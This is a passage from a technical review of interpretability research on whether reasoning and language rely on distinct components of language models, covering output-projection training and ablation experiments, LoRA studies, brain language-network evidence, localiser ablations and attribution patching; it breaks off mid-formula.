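Answer length is a bad guide to reasoning in these models. When Hu and colleagues removed the features that respond to prompt formatting and those that promote words such as "wait" and "hmm", answers shrank by more than half. Accuracy didn't fall on three of the four tests, but on AIME 2025 it fell from 26% to 20%. So the longer answers that Shao and Wu got from new output projections at 7 billion parameters may reflect a change of style.

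I would put more weight on the failure at 7 billion parameters than on the success at 1.5 billion.

 The success rests on four problems, while a separate group has found much the same failure in the same pair of models.

### Training one part and freezing the rest

Since swapping didn't work in larger models, Shao and Wu turned to training. They fine-tuned two chat models, the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct, on s1K, a set of 1,000 worked solutions. In each run they trained some parts and froze the others. They always trained the embeddings, output head and normalisation weights, because training failed to converge when the embeddings and head were frozen. Besides AIME and MATH-500, they tested the models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

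| Parts trained, besides normalisation | Weights trained, in billions | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **32 billion parameters** | | | | |
| None (original chat model) | 0 | 0.167 | 0.836 | 0.485 |
| Embeddings and head | 1.5 | 0.200 | 0.756 | 0.444 |
| Embeddings, head and output projections | 3.2 | 0.367 | 0.890 | 0.520 |
| Embeddings, head and all attention matrices | 5.6 | 0.300 | 0.886 | 0.525 |
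| Everything | 32.8 | 0.367 | 0.906 | 0.591 |
| **14 billion parameters** | | | | |
| None (original chat model) | 0 | 0.133 | 0.810 | 0.449 |
| Embeddings and head | 1.5 | 0.133 | 0.722 | 0.414 |
| Embeddings, head and output projections | 2.8 | 0.266 | 0.848 | 0.485 |
| Embeddings, head and all attention matrices | 3.7 | 0.233 | 0.854 | 0.490 |
| Everything | 14.7 | 0.266 | 0.872 | 0.530 |

In a 32-billion-parameter model, training the output projections as well as the embeddings and head raised the number of MATH-500 problems solved from 378 to 445, far too large a difference to be chance. Training only these components was also more than three times as fast as training the whole model, which is useful whatever explains the higher score.

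On AIME, the model with trained output projections matched the fully trained model at both sizes. At 32 billion parameters, both solved 11 of 30 problems. With so few problems, the true difference could still be more than 20 percentage points in either direction. Full training did better on the larger tests. At 32 billion parameters, the model with trained output projections achieved 77% of full training's gain on MATH-500 but only 33% of its gain on GPQA Diamond. At 14 billion, the figures were 61% and 44%. The 14-question gap on GPQA Diamond at 32 billion parameters could by itself be due to chance, but the 14-billion-parameter models show a gap in the same direction.

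In all six comparisons, the fully trained model did at least as well on the test as the model with trained output projections. The scores therefore don't support Shao and Wu's argument from the training curves that the fully trained model was overfitting, probably by using its large MLPs to memorise the solutions, while the other model learned to reason. If the fully trained model did memorise more, that didn't hurt it on new problems.

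The experiment's main weakness is that it lacks a control in which another part of similar size is trained without the output projections. The query, key and value projections were an obvious choice, since together they are only somewhat larger than the output projections. The down projections of 12 of the 64 layers would have matched the output projections almost exactly in size. If training either had raised the scores as much, the experiment would show that a model can learn from these solutions through any reasonably large set of weights in its middle. The run that trained only the embeddings and head isn't a substitute, because those weights act only at the two ends of the network, and training them lowered two of the three scores.

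Later studies give some idea of what the missing runs might have found. Most use low-rank adapters (LoRA), which freeze a matrix $W$ and train a small correction made from two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

The rank is the number of columns in $B$, which equals the number of rows in $A$. A rank-1 correction to a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix has 10,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 25 million in the matrix itself.

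*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best support for Shao and Wu. Akgül and colleagues took a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and a copy trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, then trained adapters to make the original imitate the copy on 100 problems. The original scored 0.233 on MATH-500 and the copy 0.492. With rank-8 adapters on all four kinds of attention matrix, the original reached 0.487, and with adapters on the output projections alone it reached 0.482. Training about 688,000 adapter parameters on the output projections therefore produced 96% of the gain. Akgül and colleagues suggest that the original model already attends to mostly the right information, and that reinforcement learning mainly changes how attention writes it into the running representation.

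But they didn't try any other kind of matrix alone either, and there may have been little to learn. In the four pairs of models they compared, reinforcement learning changed the top-ranked next token at only about 1 to 4% of positions, and the new token was nearly always among the original model's top five. Many parts of a network might be able to hold a correction that small. Distillation changes a model much more. Hu and colleagues found that the original 7-billion-parameter model and its distilled version differed on 39% of tokens, though they measured this on text from the distilled model, not the original.

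*Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (Ward, Riechers and Shai, 2025) provides evidence against the hypothesis. Ward, Riechers and Shai started from the same 32-billion-parameter chat model as Shao and Wu and fine-tuned it on a later version of the 1,000 solutions, written by R1. They put a rank-1 adapter on each of the seven matrices in each of the 64 layers. Together, the 448 adapters have less than 0.03% as many weights as the model. They raised the model's scores from 0.233 to 0.500 on AIME 2024, from 0.834 to 0.910 on MATH-500, and from 0.490 to 0.581 on GPQA Diamond. Full training reached 0.600, 0.922 and 0.591.

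They then switched off the adapters in groups. Without the attention adapters, the model got worse but still beat the original chat model. Without the MLP adapters, it did very badly, falling below the original on one of the three tests. Of the adapters on any single kind of matrix, those on the MLP's gate projection had the largest average effect on the model's predictions. These results show that when training could change every matrix, the model relied heavily on the MLP adapters. They don't show that output projections trained alone would fail, because all the adapters had trained together and the attention adapters may have depended on the MLP ones.

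On GPQA Diamond, tiny corrections spread over all the matrices came within one point of full training, while Shao and Wu fell seven points short after training 1.7 billion weights in one kind of matrix, plus the embeddings and head. The two gaps aren't strictly comparable because the solutions and test settings differed, but they suggest that access to the MLPs can matter more than the number of trainable weights. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) reports a similar pattern for adapters in general. Adapters on MLPs alone reached the same minimum loss as adapters on MLPs and attention together, while adapters on attention alone did significantly worse.

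These findings can all be true. Training only the output projections can bring out much of a model's reasoning, especially when the model already solves many of the problems, and so can training only the MLPs. That would make the output projection a convenient place to intervene without showing that reasoning is located there.

### Destroying one part at a time

The fourth test is the only one about conversation. Shao and Wu destroyed one kind of matrix in layers 5 to 30 of Qwen2.5-32B, either by setting every weight to zero or by replacing the weights with small random numbers. They then gave the model their request for a paragraph about reading books and graded the output on their four-level scale.

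| Part destroyed in layers 5 to 30 | Set to zero | Replaced with random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Query projection | Nonsense | Nonsense |
| Key projection | Nonsense | Nonsense |
| Value projection | Fits the context | Grammatical but irrelevant |
| Output projection | Fits the context | Fits the context |
| Up projection (MLP) | Nonsense | Nonsense |
| Gate projection (MLP) | Nonsense | Nonsense |
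| Down projection (MLP) | Nonsense | Nonsense |

Removing the layers altogether also produced nonsense. Shao and Wu conclude that the MLPs and the query and key projections are essential for conversation, that the value projection plays a minor part, and that the output projection is unimportant.

The formula for attention leads to a different interpretation. In it, the output projection $W_o$ multiplies a sum of the values $W_v x_s$, weighted by $a_{ts}$. If $W_o$ is zero, the result is zero whatever the sum contains. If $W_v$ is zero, every term in the sum is zero, so the result is again zero:

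$$0 \cdot \sum_{s \le t} a_{ts} W_v x_s \;=\; W_o \sum_{s \le t} a_{ts} \cdot 0 \;=\; 0$$

Setting either matrix to zero therefore creates the same network, with no attention in layers 5 to 30. (Qwen's value projection also adds a constant, but Shao and Wu set that to zero too, and the output projection has no constant.) The two rows have to agree, apart from randomness in picking tokens, so the first column can't be used to separate the effects of the two projections.

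Setting the query or key projection to zero does something else. Every dot product between a query and a key becomes zero, and softmax turns a list of equal numbers into equal weights:

$$a_{ts} = \frac{e^0}{\sum_{r \le t} e^0} = \frac{1}{t}, \qquad \mathrm{Attn}(x_t) = W_o\, \frac{1}{t}\sum_{s \le t} W_v x_s$$

Attention still runs, but every head now averages the whole text so far, regardless of relevance. Each of the 26 layers then adds this average to the running representation. The table therefore compares absent attention with scrambled attention, and shows that the model performs better with no information from attention than with the wrong information.

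This undermines the conclusion about queries and keys. When the output projection is zero, the queries and keys in those layers have no effect, because the model multiplies everything they influence by zero. The model still writes its paragraph about reading, so the query and key projections in these layers can't be necessary for it. Destroying them does harm because of what the damaged heads then output.

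The three MLP rows in the first column also describe a single network. The gate function in Qwen's models maps zero to zero, so setting any of the three matrices to zero makes the MLP output zero. The seven rows in that column therefore cover only three different experiments: no attention, uniform attention and no MLP.

The model wrote an irrelevant sentence when the value projection was replaced with random numbers, but a suitable paragraph when the output projection was. The two replacements may not disturb the model equally, though. Random values still pass through a trained output projection, whereas a random output projection acts on trained values, and Shao and Wu don't report how much noise each one adds. The difference is also only one grade on one request. Still, it is surprising that a model can write a sensible paragraph with random output projections in 26 of its layers, and this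 deserves a follow-up.

The same algebra applies to single attention heads. Each head has its own block of columns in the output projection, and setting that block to zero removes the head's contribution, just as setting its values to zero would. Akgül and colleagues cite *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) as evidence that reinforcement learning works through a small number of newly important heads. If so, attention matters for the reasoning that models gain from this training, but a head's importance is no evidence that its output projection is responsible rather than its values.

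The choice of layers also limits the result. Shao and Wu chose layers 5 to 30 because destroying parts in early or late layers always produced nonsense, and damaging more layers often reduced every output to nonsense. Their account implies that conversation depends on the output projections in some of the other 38 layers. At most, the test supports the conclusion that the model can write a paragraph on a familiar topic without attention in layers 5 to 30, but not without the MLPs in those layers. Attention in the remaining layers can still carry the request to the position where the model writes its reply.

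Most importantly, the paper didn't test reasoning after destroying the output projections. Running the damaged model on MATH-500 would have shown whether it lost reasoning but could still write a paragraph. The damaged model was also an ordinary base model, not one trained for reasoning. It would very probably do worse at mathematics, since it has no attention in two-fifths of its layers, but it might also forget the user's name or lose track of an earlier turn. By the same algebra, a model without value projections would fail in the same way.

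### The division of labour and the plug-in

From these results, Shao and Wu conjecture that output projections and the rest of the model have roughly separate functions. They also conjecture that output projections can act as a plug-in. Developers could keep the rest of the model frozen and install one set of output projections for reasoning and another for a specialised field.

The paper is fairly open about the limits of its evidence. It calls the observations behind its first conjecture "admittedly weaker" and acknowledges that it tested few model families and few kinds of reasoning, that some judgements were qualitative, and that it has no theory of what the output projection does in reasoning. It relies on agreement between its different kinds of evidence instead of significance tests. This would be more persuasive if the tests agreed more closely, but the swap worked at only one size,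 and the destruction test measured a different ability.

The first conjecture also fits badly with how Shao and Wu trained their models. It assigns the embeddings, output head and normalisation to conversation, but all three were trainable whenever the output projections learned to reason, and training failed without the embeddings and head. Their proposed plug-in has the same problem. It would store a chat model and a reasoning model together and switch between them, but the parts to switch include the embeddings, head and normalisation as well as the output projections. Together these parts make up about 10% of the model, so the plug-in would still save a lot of memory, and engineers could use it even if the theory behind it were wrong.

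On present evidence, a developer who wanted to add a new field to a model would do better to start with the MLPs, which Shao and Wu would leave frozen, than with the output projections. *Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA* (2026) compares adapters on different matrices as small Qwen models learn new tasks. In a 3-billion-parameter model, adapters on the query, key and value projections alone reached 45% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, while adapters on the full set of matrices reached 94%. Adapters on the MLPs alone came within one point of the full set on average over the tasks. The comparison doesn't include output projections alone, so they might do better than the other attention matrices.

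## Do language models have a language network like the brain's?

Shao and Wu looked for reasoning in one kind of weight matrix. Other researchers use a method from brain imaging to test whether language and reasoning depend on different parts of a language model, as they seem to in the human brain.

### Language and reasoning in the brain

Reading, listening, speaking and signing all engage the same group of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left side. Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024), in *The language network as a natural kind*, argue that these areas form a single network because they are strongly interconnected, damage to them impairs language, and they respond to language far more than to anything else. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, report that arithmetic, computer code, music and thoughts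 about other people's minds leave these areas mostly inactive.

The multiple demand network, which lies mainly in the frontal and parietal lobes of both hemispheres, supports working memory and attention. It becomes more active as a task gets harder, whether the task is spatial, verbal or mathematical. If this network does the reasoning and the language network handles only language, a person could lose one ability and keep the other.

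Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, tested this in healthy adults, using brain scans, and in two patients with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. In one task, people saw pairs of number lists and worked out the rule that turned one list into the other, such as adding 2 to every number or dropping repeated ones. In the scanner, they also applied rules they had been given. Subtracting the brain activity recorded while people applied a rule from the activity recorded while they worked one out should leave the activity specific to finding a rule.

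Another task used syllogisms. Given "If the block is large, then it is not yellow", it is easy to conclude that a large block is not yellow, and harder to conclude that a yellow block is not large. The researchers subtracted brain activity during the easy problems from activity during the hard ones. They did the same with easy and hard puzzles made of geometric patterns. They scanned between 17 and 23 participants for each task. The language network showed little or no extra activity for any of the three kinds of reasoning, although it responded strongly to sentences in the same people.

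The patients were G.S., aged 50, and S.A., aged 78, who was injured at 45. Both had extensive damage to the language areas and scored at or below chance on tests of understanding spoken or written sentences. Yet they scored 26 and 25 out of 30 on a standard pattern-completion test. They did as well as a control group on the number lists and could explain some of the rules with gestures or a sketch, as Michalowski (2026) reports in *Separating logic and language*.

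This is only a single dissociation, but a difference in difficulty can't easily explain it, because G.S. and S.A. lost the practised ability and kept the unusual one.

The evidence is weaker for deduction than for finding rules. Subtracting the response to easy syllogisms from the response to hard ones also removes any language processing that both need equally. The patients' results can't resolve this, because syllogisms consist of sentences and the pattern test the patients passed draws on both deduction and rule-finding. Kean and colleagues also limit their conclusion to mature brains, so language could still help children learn to reason.

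The scans also showed that different kinds of reasoning use different parts of the brain. Finding rules engaged the multiple demand network, but deduction engaged areas outside both that network and the language network. A competition mathematics problem probably needs both kinds of reasoning, so even a language model organized exactly like the human brain would not have a single reasoning component.

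### Disagreement among neuroscientists

*Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* presents evidence that people with severe aphasia reason badly, and attributes its disagreement with the well-known case studies to the choice of patients. In its account, many patients in those studies had mainly lost grammar. They could still match single words to pictures, and may have kept enough inner speech to talk themselves through a puzzle. Patients who can't produce meaningful language at all did worse on reasoning. G.S. and S.A.'s scores on sentence tests don't fully answer this objection, since someone who had lost grammar but kept many words would also fail those tests.

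However, a stroke large enough to destroy a person's language often damages neighbouring networks as well, so many patients will lose both abilities even if the two are separate. A patient who has lost most of their language but can still solve the puzzles is harder to explain if the two are not separate. If that patient is relying on inner speech, it must be a kind that survives when they can barely understand a sentence.

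Neuroscientists also disagree about the language network itself. Murphy and Woolnough (2024), in *The language network is topographically diverse and driven by rapid syntactic inferences*, agree with Fedorenko and colleagues that the back of the temporal lobe may be the network's most critical part, but emphasise differences within the network. Other critics reject the idea of a separate network and think language is spread throughout the brain, with each region doing several jobs depending on its connections at the time. On one version of this view, compact language regions appear only because researchers average over many different words, and each word involves a much wider set of areas. Averaging could have the same effect in a language model, since researchers also use it to find language units there.

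### Formal and functional competence

Mahowald and colleagues used the brain evidence to divide language skill into formal and functional competence. Formal competence is command of a language's rules and patterns, such as knowing that "blick" could be an English word and "bnick" could not, that "the dogs in my bedroom" takes "are", and that "a beautiful five days in New York" is fine although "a days" is not. Functional competence is using language to do things in the world. It depends on abilities that aren't specific to language, which they group into formal reasoning, world knowledge, keeping track of a situation, and social understanding.

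A model can be much better at language than at thinking. GPT-2, a model from 2019, continued the prompt "The meaning of life is" with "something simple that has nothing to do with who we are". The grammar is good, but the text soon stops making sense. Mahowald and colleagues warn against two inferences that people often make from such text: that a system that writes well must think well, and that a system that thinks badly must be a bad model of language.

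They judged the formal competence of language models in English to be close to human level and their functional competence to be patchy. Their judgement about reasoning is out of date, since reasoning models now solve most of the problems on exams such as AIME, but their proposal about structure doesn't depend on it. They suggest that to use language as people do, a model would have to master both kinds of competence, and that this could require specialised mechanisms for formal competence, separate from those for functional competence.

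The idea that language models have a language network like the brain's is a conjecture, and evidence from the human brain can't settle it. Brains may separate language from reasoning because of how they grow, how they evolved or how much energy they can use, and none of these reasons applies to a transformer. A language model also learns its reasoning from text, whereas babies show some signs of reasoning before they can talk.

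The proposal also divides abilities differently from Shao and Wu, because holding a good conversation, like reasoning, belongs mostly to functional competence. Casto, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?* that understanding goes beyond the surface meaning of the words to a rich mental model of the situation they describe. A person who hears "It's cold in here" and closes the window has used grammar, knowledge of windows and a guess about what the speaker wants. The brain evidence therefore supports a separation between reasoning and grammar much better than one between reasoning and conversation.

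### How a localiser works in a model

Brain areas differ slightly in position from one person to the next, so neuroscientists use a localiser to find each person's language network. The person reads sentences and lists of made-up words in the scanner, and the researchers pick out the places that respond more to the sentences. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, adapted this test to language models:

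1. They gave the model 240 sentences of 12 words each, and 240 strings of 12 pronounceable non-words such as "LUT REE UMLY LOND".
2. After every layer, they recorded each number in the running representation at the last token. They call each of these numbers a unit. A Llama model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per position has $32 \times 4{,}096 = 131{,}072$ units.
3. They ranked the units by how reliably each one was more active for sentences than for non-words.
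4. They ablated a small fraction from the top of the ranking and tested the model again.
5. They repeated the test with equally many units chosen at random from the rest, using three random sets for each model.

The ranking uses Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between two averages by the uncertainty in that difference. With average activations $\bar{a}_S$ for sentences and $\bar{a}_N$ for non-words, and standard deviations $s_S$ and $s_N$:

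$$t = \frac{\bar{a}_S - \bar{a}_N}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_S^2}{240} + \dfrac{s_N^2}{240}}}$$

A hypothetical unit that averages 1.2 on sentences and 0.9 on non-words, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on both, has a $t$ of about 6.6. Another unit averages 3 higher on sentences than on non-words, but its standard deviation is 10, so its $t$ is only about 3.3. The first unit ranks higher even though its difference is a tenth as large. A unit that responded strongly to relative clauses and to nothing else would also rank fairly low, because most of the sentences wouldn't activate it.

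Every ranking has a top 1%, even one based on pure noise, so the ranking alone doesn't show that a model has language units.

The ablation is also less specific than the word "unit" suggests. Each unit is one entry in the running representation that every layer adds to, rather than an MLP neuron or an attention head. Suppose the embedding puts 2 into an entry and each of the first five layers adds 1. Setting that entry to zero after layer 5 removes all 7, not just the 1 that layer 5 added. The method therefore finds entries where information about sentences collects, but doesn't identify which parts of the model put it there.

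The same entry also counts as a separate unit after each layer. The top 1% of units in the Llama example is about 1,311 units, which could be just 41 entries, each erased after all 32 layers. A random 1% would erase over a thousand different entries, most of them after only one layer. Random sets with the same arrangement across layers would make a fairer comparison.

### Evidence for language units

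AlKhamissi and colleagues ablated units in ten models from several developers, with up to 13 billion parameters. After they removed the top 1% of language units from Mistral-7B, the model continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating "fool". With a random 1% removed, it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog". The other models shown in the paper failed in similar ways.

They measured the damage on three sets of language tests. SyntaxGym and BLiMP mostly check whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one, while GLUE covers a wider range of tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a review. Removing 0.125% of the units, about 164 in the Llama example, lowered scores with an effect size of 0.8, compared with 0.1 for random units. An effect size is the change in score divided by the usual spread of scores, so if scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, an effect size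 of 0.8 would be a loss of 16 points.

The units also behaved somewhat like the brain's language network when tested on new material. They responded most to ordinary sentences and less to scrambled words or to grammatical nonsense, such as "the bonter melivered the perlen". They responded more to natural language than to equations, computer code or random characters. Small sets of language units also predicted the brain activity of people reading better than small sets of randomly chosen ones did.

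*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, a later study by Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, used localisers for 67 features of English syntax in seven models. The units they found responded consistently across sentences, and the models' grammatical performance depended on them. Different kinds of agreement, such as that between a subject and its verb, shared units. There would be little reason to expect this overlap if the first localiser had merely found a few units whose loss breaks everything.

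There is good evidence that small sets of units are especially important for producing grammatical English. But it doesn't show the dissociation seen in G.S. and S.A., because the damaged models couldn't do anything else either. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge this, explaining that a model without its language units can't understand instructions, so it fails every task given in words. They regard this as a general limitation, since language models take only language as input.

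That seems too pessimistic, because a model can also read "86 + 15 =" or a few lines of code, and the language units respond less to these than to sentences. Ablating the units and testing the model on bare sums would be much closer to what the patients did. If the model still answered 101 but could no longer write a sentence, that would be a surprising and useful result. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) reports a separation of this kind when neurons are chosen by their estimated effect on the answer instead of by their activity.

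The GLUE results are slight evidence in the same direction. Scores fell much more on judging sentiment and whether a sentence is acceptable than on two tasks that involve drawing an inference from a text. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that the inference tasks may depend more on other units. But a model that starts close to guessing on a task can't lose much, so interpreting the smaller drops requires comparing them with the starting scores.

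### Reasoning units are harder to find

AlKhamissi and colleagues next tried the localiser for the multiple demand network, which compares hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic, here written out in words. They ablated the top 1% of units it ranked in each of ten chat models and tested the models on 4,914 multiple-choice mathematics questions at five levels of difficulty. If the units served demanding thought in general, ablating them should have hurt performance most on the hardest questions. Three of the ten models showed this pattern, and in the others it was weaker or absent.

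The experiment may not have tested the hypothesis fairly. Each question had four possible answers, so guessing gives 25%. If a small model already scores near 25% on the hardest questions, its score has little room to fall, whatever the researchers remove. They also tried removing only one fraction of units and used only one set of questions, and the largest model had 13 billion parameters.

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, repeated the test on a much larger scale, with 11 language models and 5 models that also take images, ranging from 3 to 90 billion parameters. In each model, they separately ablated the most active 1% of units, the 1% with the lowest activation during the task, and 15 random sets of the same size, setting the units to zero. They had the models write out an answer instead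 of comparing the probabilities of the options.

Contrary to expectation, removing the most active units did not do significantly more harm than the comparison ablations on any of the three mathematical or three social tests. On the main mathematics test, removing the *least* active units did significantly more harm than removing either the most active units or random ones.

They also tested how removing the units for hard arithmetic affected performance on three sets of stories about what people believe. On all three, it hurt more than removing the units that a social localiser had picked out. A comparison of 11 models can easily miss a modest effect, so the lack of a significant difference on mathematics isn't decisive. An effect in the wrong direction on all three story sets is harder to dismiss. Two of the researchers behind the original localiser study also worked on this one, so the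 team is unlikely to have misapplied the method through unfamiliarity.

Setting the least active units to zero may have done harm because those units weren't idle. Numbers in the running representation can be negative, so if "lowest activation" picked out strongly negative units, setting them to zero was a large change. A better comparison would use units whose activity hardly differs between the two kinds of problem.

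The localiser may also be too narrow. Jamaa and colleagues note that it covers only addition and subtraction, and suggest adding multiplication, logic puzzles and tests of memory. The results of Kean and colleagues give another reason to broaden it. If people use areas outside the multiple demand network for deduction, there is no particular reason to expect a localiser made for that network to find deduction in a model. Hard sums may also contain longer numbers than easy ones, and a unit that responds to long numbers would then be mistaken for a reasoning unit.

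A different kind of model shows more clearly how weak the selectivity can be. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) describes a network trained to form brain-like maps, in which units with similar responses lie close together. The researchers found 586 units that preferred mathematical questions to questions about stories, and 598 that preferred stories about beliefs. Their selectivity ($d'$), the difference between average responses divided by the spread of responses, was 0.54 for the mathematical units and 0.15 for the belief units. If the responses follow a bell curve, a typical mathematical unit would respond more strongly to a random mathematical question than to a random story question about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for a unit with no preference. The figure for the belief units is about 54%. Preferences this small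 can be detected reliably with hundreds of stimuli or units, but they don't show that the units are dedicated to one ability.

### Activity is a poor guide to importance

Wu and colleagues' comparison of English and Chinese helps explain these failures. A localiser ranks neurons by activity, but in their models, ranking neurons by their estimated effect gave different results.

Five of the 17 models showed a full double dissociation, with no obvious pattern among them. They come from three families and range from 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama and the 24-billion-parameter Mistral did not show one. The result also didn't depend simply on how many neurons the researchers removed, since the Chinese effect stayed stable as they changed the fraction. Wu and colleagues conclude only that most models contain some structure specific to a language.

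This also raises a doubt about the "language units". AlKhamissi and colleagues used English for both the localiser sentences and the tests, so the units may serve English more than language in general. If a model lost its English grammar but could still write good Chinese, it would be misleading to say it had lost its language network.

Still, the localiser works much better for grammar than for reasoning, plausibly because of the contrasts it relies on. Nearly every sentence needs grammar and a list of non-words needs almost none, so the contrast between them is large and isolates grammar fairly well. Hard and easy arithmetic need most of the same operations, so the contrast is small, and it varies with the strategy the model uses. The failure to find reasoning units this way is therefore weak evidence that models have none.

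### Beyond grammar

Understanding a speaker often means inferring what the words don't state, such as that a remark is ironic or that a question is meant as a request. Linguists call this pragmatics. It is much closer to conversation than the grammar that BLiMP tests. In people, it draws partly on the theory of mind network, a set of brain areas for reasoning about what others believe and want.

AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for theory of mind units with only ten stories about false beliefs and ten about outdated photographs, and found a clear effect in four of ten models. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) used 1,400 items based on material from brain studies. In one, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl and Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out. The model has to identify where Tom will look first. A matching item also involves outdated information,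 but not a mind. A bus company has changed its timetable, and the model has to identify what the old printed schedule shows.

They made eight localisers from these items and ablated up to 1% of the units in 20 models. As a comparison, they removed equally many units that hardly distinguished between the two kinds of item, which avoids the problem with strongly negative units. They then tested the models on theory of mind, pragmatics and general language ability. Here are the average effects over all models and localisers, where a higher number means more harm:

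| Effect of removing the social units | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind, compared with the intact model | 0.25 | 0.14 to 0.35 |
| Theory of mind, compared with removing the other units | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Pragmatics, compared with the intact model | 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.39 |
| Pragmatics, compared with removing the other units | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.12 |
| General language ability, compared with the intact model | 0.13 | −0.10 to 0.35 |
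| Extra harm to pragmatics over general language ability | 0.17 | −0.07 to 0.41 |

Removing the same units impaired both theory of mind and pragmatics, as Tsvilodub and colleagues had predicted. But removing units that barely responded to the social contrast did about three-quarters as much damage, so most of the harm had little to do with which units were removed. If the estimates are on the log-odds scale that such analyses normally use, a model that scored 70% on pragmatics would fall to about 63% without its social units and to about 65% without the barely responsive ones.

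The evidence that grammar survives is also weak. The interval for general language ability includes zero, so the researchers found no reliable loss, but it also includes 0.30, the full effect on pragmatics. So the experiment couldn't show that pragmatics suffered more than general language ability, which a separation between grammar and conversation would require.

The localisers based on false beliefs and on economic games accounted for most of the extra harm. The one closest to conversation was based on judging whether a remark was literal, ironic, deceitful or meaningless, and the units it found were no more important than the comparison units. Tsvilodub and colleagues call this puzzling. It may be another case where the units that respond most to a distinction aren't the ones the model uses to make it.

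Stronger evidence comes from the scores of intact models. Across 48 models, those that did better on theory of mind also tended to do better on pragmatics, with a correlation of 0.68. After the researchers controlled for model size and whether the model had further training after pretraining, theory of mind scores predicted pragmatics scores better than general language scores did. This fits the idea that handling a conversation depends on something beyond grammar, but it doesn't show that the two abilities share units, because better training data could improve both for unrelated reasons.

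A further test suggests what the shared units might do. Removing the units identified by some of the more successful localisers had a similar effect on entity tracking, a task in which a model follows objects as they move from place to place. The example of Tom's keys requires this kind of tracking, as does a conversation in which "it" refers to something from three turns ago. A long algebraic solution also requires tracking which quantity has which value. If the social units mainly do this kind of tracking, damaging them could harm both reasoning and conversation.

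## Do language tasks and reasoning tasks use different neurons?

Localisers rank units by how active they are, which is a poor guide to how much a model's answers depend on them. Two larger studies instead ranked parts of a model by their estimated effect on its answers, then compared the parts that matter for grammar with those that matter for reasoning. Hanna and colleagues found no single region for grammar, while Han and colleagues found four fairly distinct sets of neurons, one of them for language, though these results conflict less than they seem to.

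### An early attempt with computer code

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, tried to remove a model's ability to predict computer code while keeping its ability to predict ordinary text. They scored each neuron by dividing its average absolute activation on code by its average absolute activation on general text. They then set the highest-scoring 2% of neurons to zero, recalculated the scores for the damaged model, and repeated this up to 50 times.

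Removing neurons from Meta's 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model could lower accuracy by about 35% on code and 5% on general text, or by about 80% on code and 20% on general text. Removing the model's ability in Python while keeping its ability in other programming languages worked less well. In a smaller OPT model, accuracy fell by up to 59.6 percentage points more on code than on text when MLP neurons were removed, but by only 28.4 points more when the corresponding units inside attention were removed. MLP neurons were more specialised in three of the four models compared this way, and in the fourth there was no real difference.

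Code looks very different from prose, though. Neurons that respond to brackets and indentation could produce this result even if the model used the same neurons to reason about code and about everything else.

### Estimating the effect of every neuron

Activation patching could measure each neuron's effect on the choice between "are" and "is" after "The keys on the cabinet" by replacing the neuron's value with its value from "The key on the cabinet". But Qwen2.5-32B has 27,648 MLP neurons in each of its 64 layers, so testing them all one at a time would take about 1.77 million runs for a single pair of sentences.

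Attribution patching estimates all these effects from one forward run on each sentence and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find how a small change anywhere in the network would alter the output. The score of neuron $i$ is its difference in activation times a gradient:

$$\text{score}_i = \left(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{altered}}\right) \times \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}$$

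Here $L$ is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one, and the gradient $\partial L / \partial z_i$ is how fast $L$ changes as the neuron's activation increases.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 for "keys" and 4 for "key", and its gradient is 0.3. Its score is $2 \times 0.3 = 0.6$, so patching in the 4 should reduce the lead of "are" by about 0.6. Another neuron has activations of 9 and 2 but a gradient of only 0.01, so its score is 0.07. The second neuron responds much more strongly to the plural, and a localiser might well rank it higher, but the model's choice of verb hardly depends on it.

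Arithmetic works the same way. "86 + 15 =" should continue with 101, and "86 + 16 =" with 102. Neurons score high if they distinguish 15 from 16 and pass that difference on to the answer. A neuron that represents the 86 identically in both sums scores zero, although the model can't do the sum without that number. Adding up scores over many pairs that change different numbers partly solves this problem. But a neuron that does the same job in both versions of every pair, such as registering that the text is a sum, still scores zero.

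Using the gradient also means treating a neuron's effect as a straight line. If the effect levels off above an activation of 5, the gradient at 6 is zero and so is the score, even though lowering the activation to 4 would change the answer. Hanna and colleagues reduce this error by averaging the gradient over several points between the two inputs. In this example, half the points lie above 5, where the gradient is 0, and half lie below it, where the gradient is 1. The average is 0.5, which gives the correct score of $2 \times 0.5 = 1$.

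### Circuits for grammar and for other tasks

Hanna and colleagues used these estimates to find circuits. They treated each attention head and each whole MLP as one component, and scored the edges, which are connections that carry one component's output into a later component's input. They added edges to the circuit in order of estimated effect until it could do most of the task while every edge outside it carried values from the altered sentence.

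They measured success by faithfulness:

$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\emptyset}{m - m_\emptyset}$$

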